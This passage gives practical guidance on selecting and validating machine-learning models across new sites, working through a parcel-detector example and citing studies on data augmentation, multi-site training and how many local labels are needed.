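Different targets often favour different models, but a team has to choose one. Suppose version A of the parcel detector is 91% accurate at held-out warehouses but catches only 60% of wet parcels, while version B is 90% accurate and catches 82%. Averaging the two scores would hide how many wet parcels each version misses. A clearer rule is to require that a version catch at least 75% of wet parcels, then choose the one that is most accurate at held-out warehouses among those that qualify, which here is B. The team should set this minimum before it sees the results.

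Each extra check takes labelled cases away from training, and a good model can fail a small test by chance. If a good model has an independent 10% chance of failing each check, it will fail at least one of two checks 19% of the time, and at least one of five 41% of the time. One or two checks on the most serious remaining risks are usually enough, unless regulation or safety requires more.

### Where the procedure depends on judgement

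Evidence conflicts on whether training on data from more sites helps. Models for robots and camera traps benefit from more places, but *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021) found no gain from extra clinical sites once training included data augmentation. In the COVID-19 study by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on several hospital trusts did no better than ready-made models from single trusts. One possible reason is that augmentation can imitate a change of scanner but not a new room with unfamiliar objects. A team that expects mostly changes in brightness or contrast might therefore try augmentation before collecting data from more sites.

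There is also no agreed minimum number of local labels. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears* (2024), adding 20 images from a new hospital to the training data noticeably improved sensitivity. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), fine-tuning an ultrasound model on two images made it worse, while results improved with four or more. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), a method that used no local labels beat fine-tuning the whole network on fewer than 1,000 labels. These studies differ in task, starting model and training method, so the 200 labels in the parcel example are a reasonable starting point rather than a proven threshold.

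Other answers depend on forecasts, such as how much a new warehouse will differ from the old ones, or on values, such as how much average accuracy to give up for a rare group. Jeon and colleagues say that predicting whether a general model will work at a new site and telling when it needs an update are open problems. Until there are better methods, a team can run the old model alongside each new version and switch only when the new one does better on recent labelled cases.
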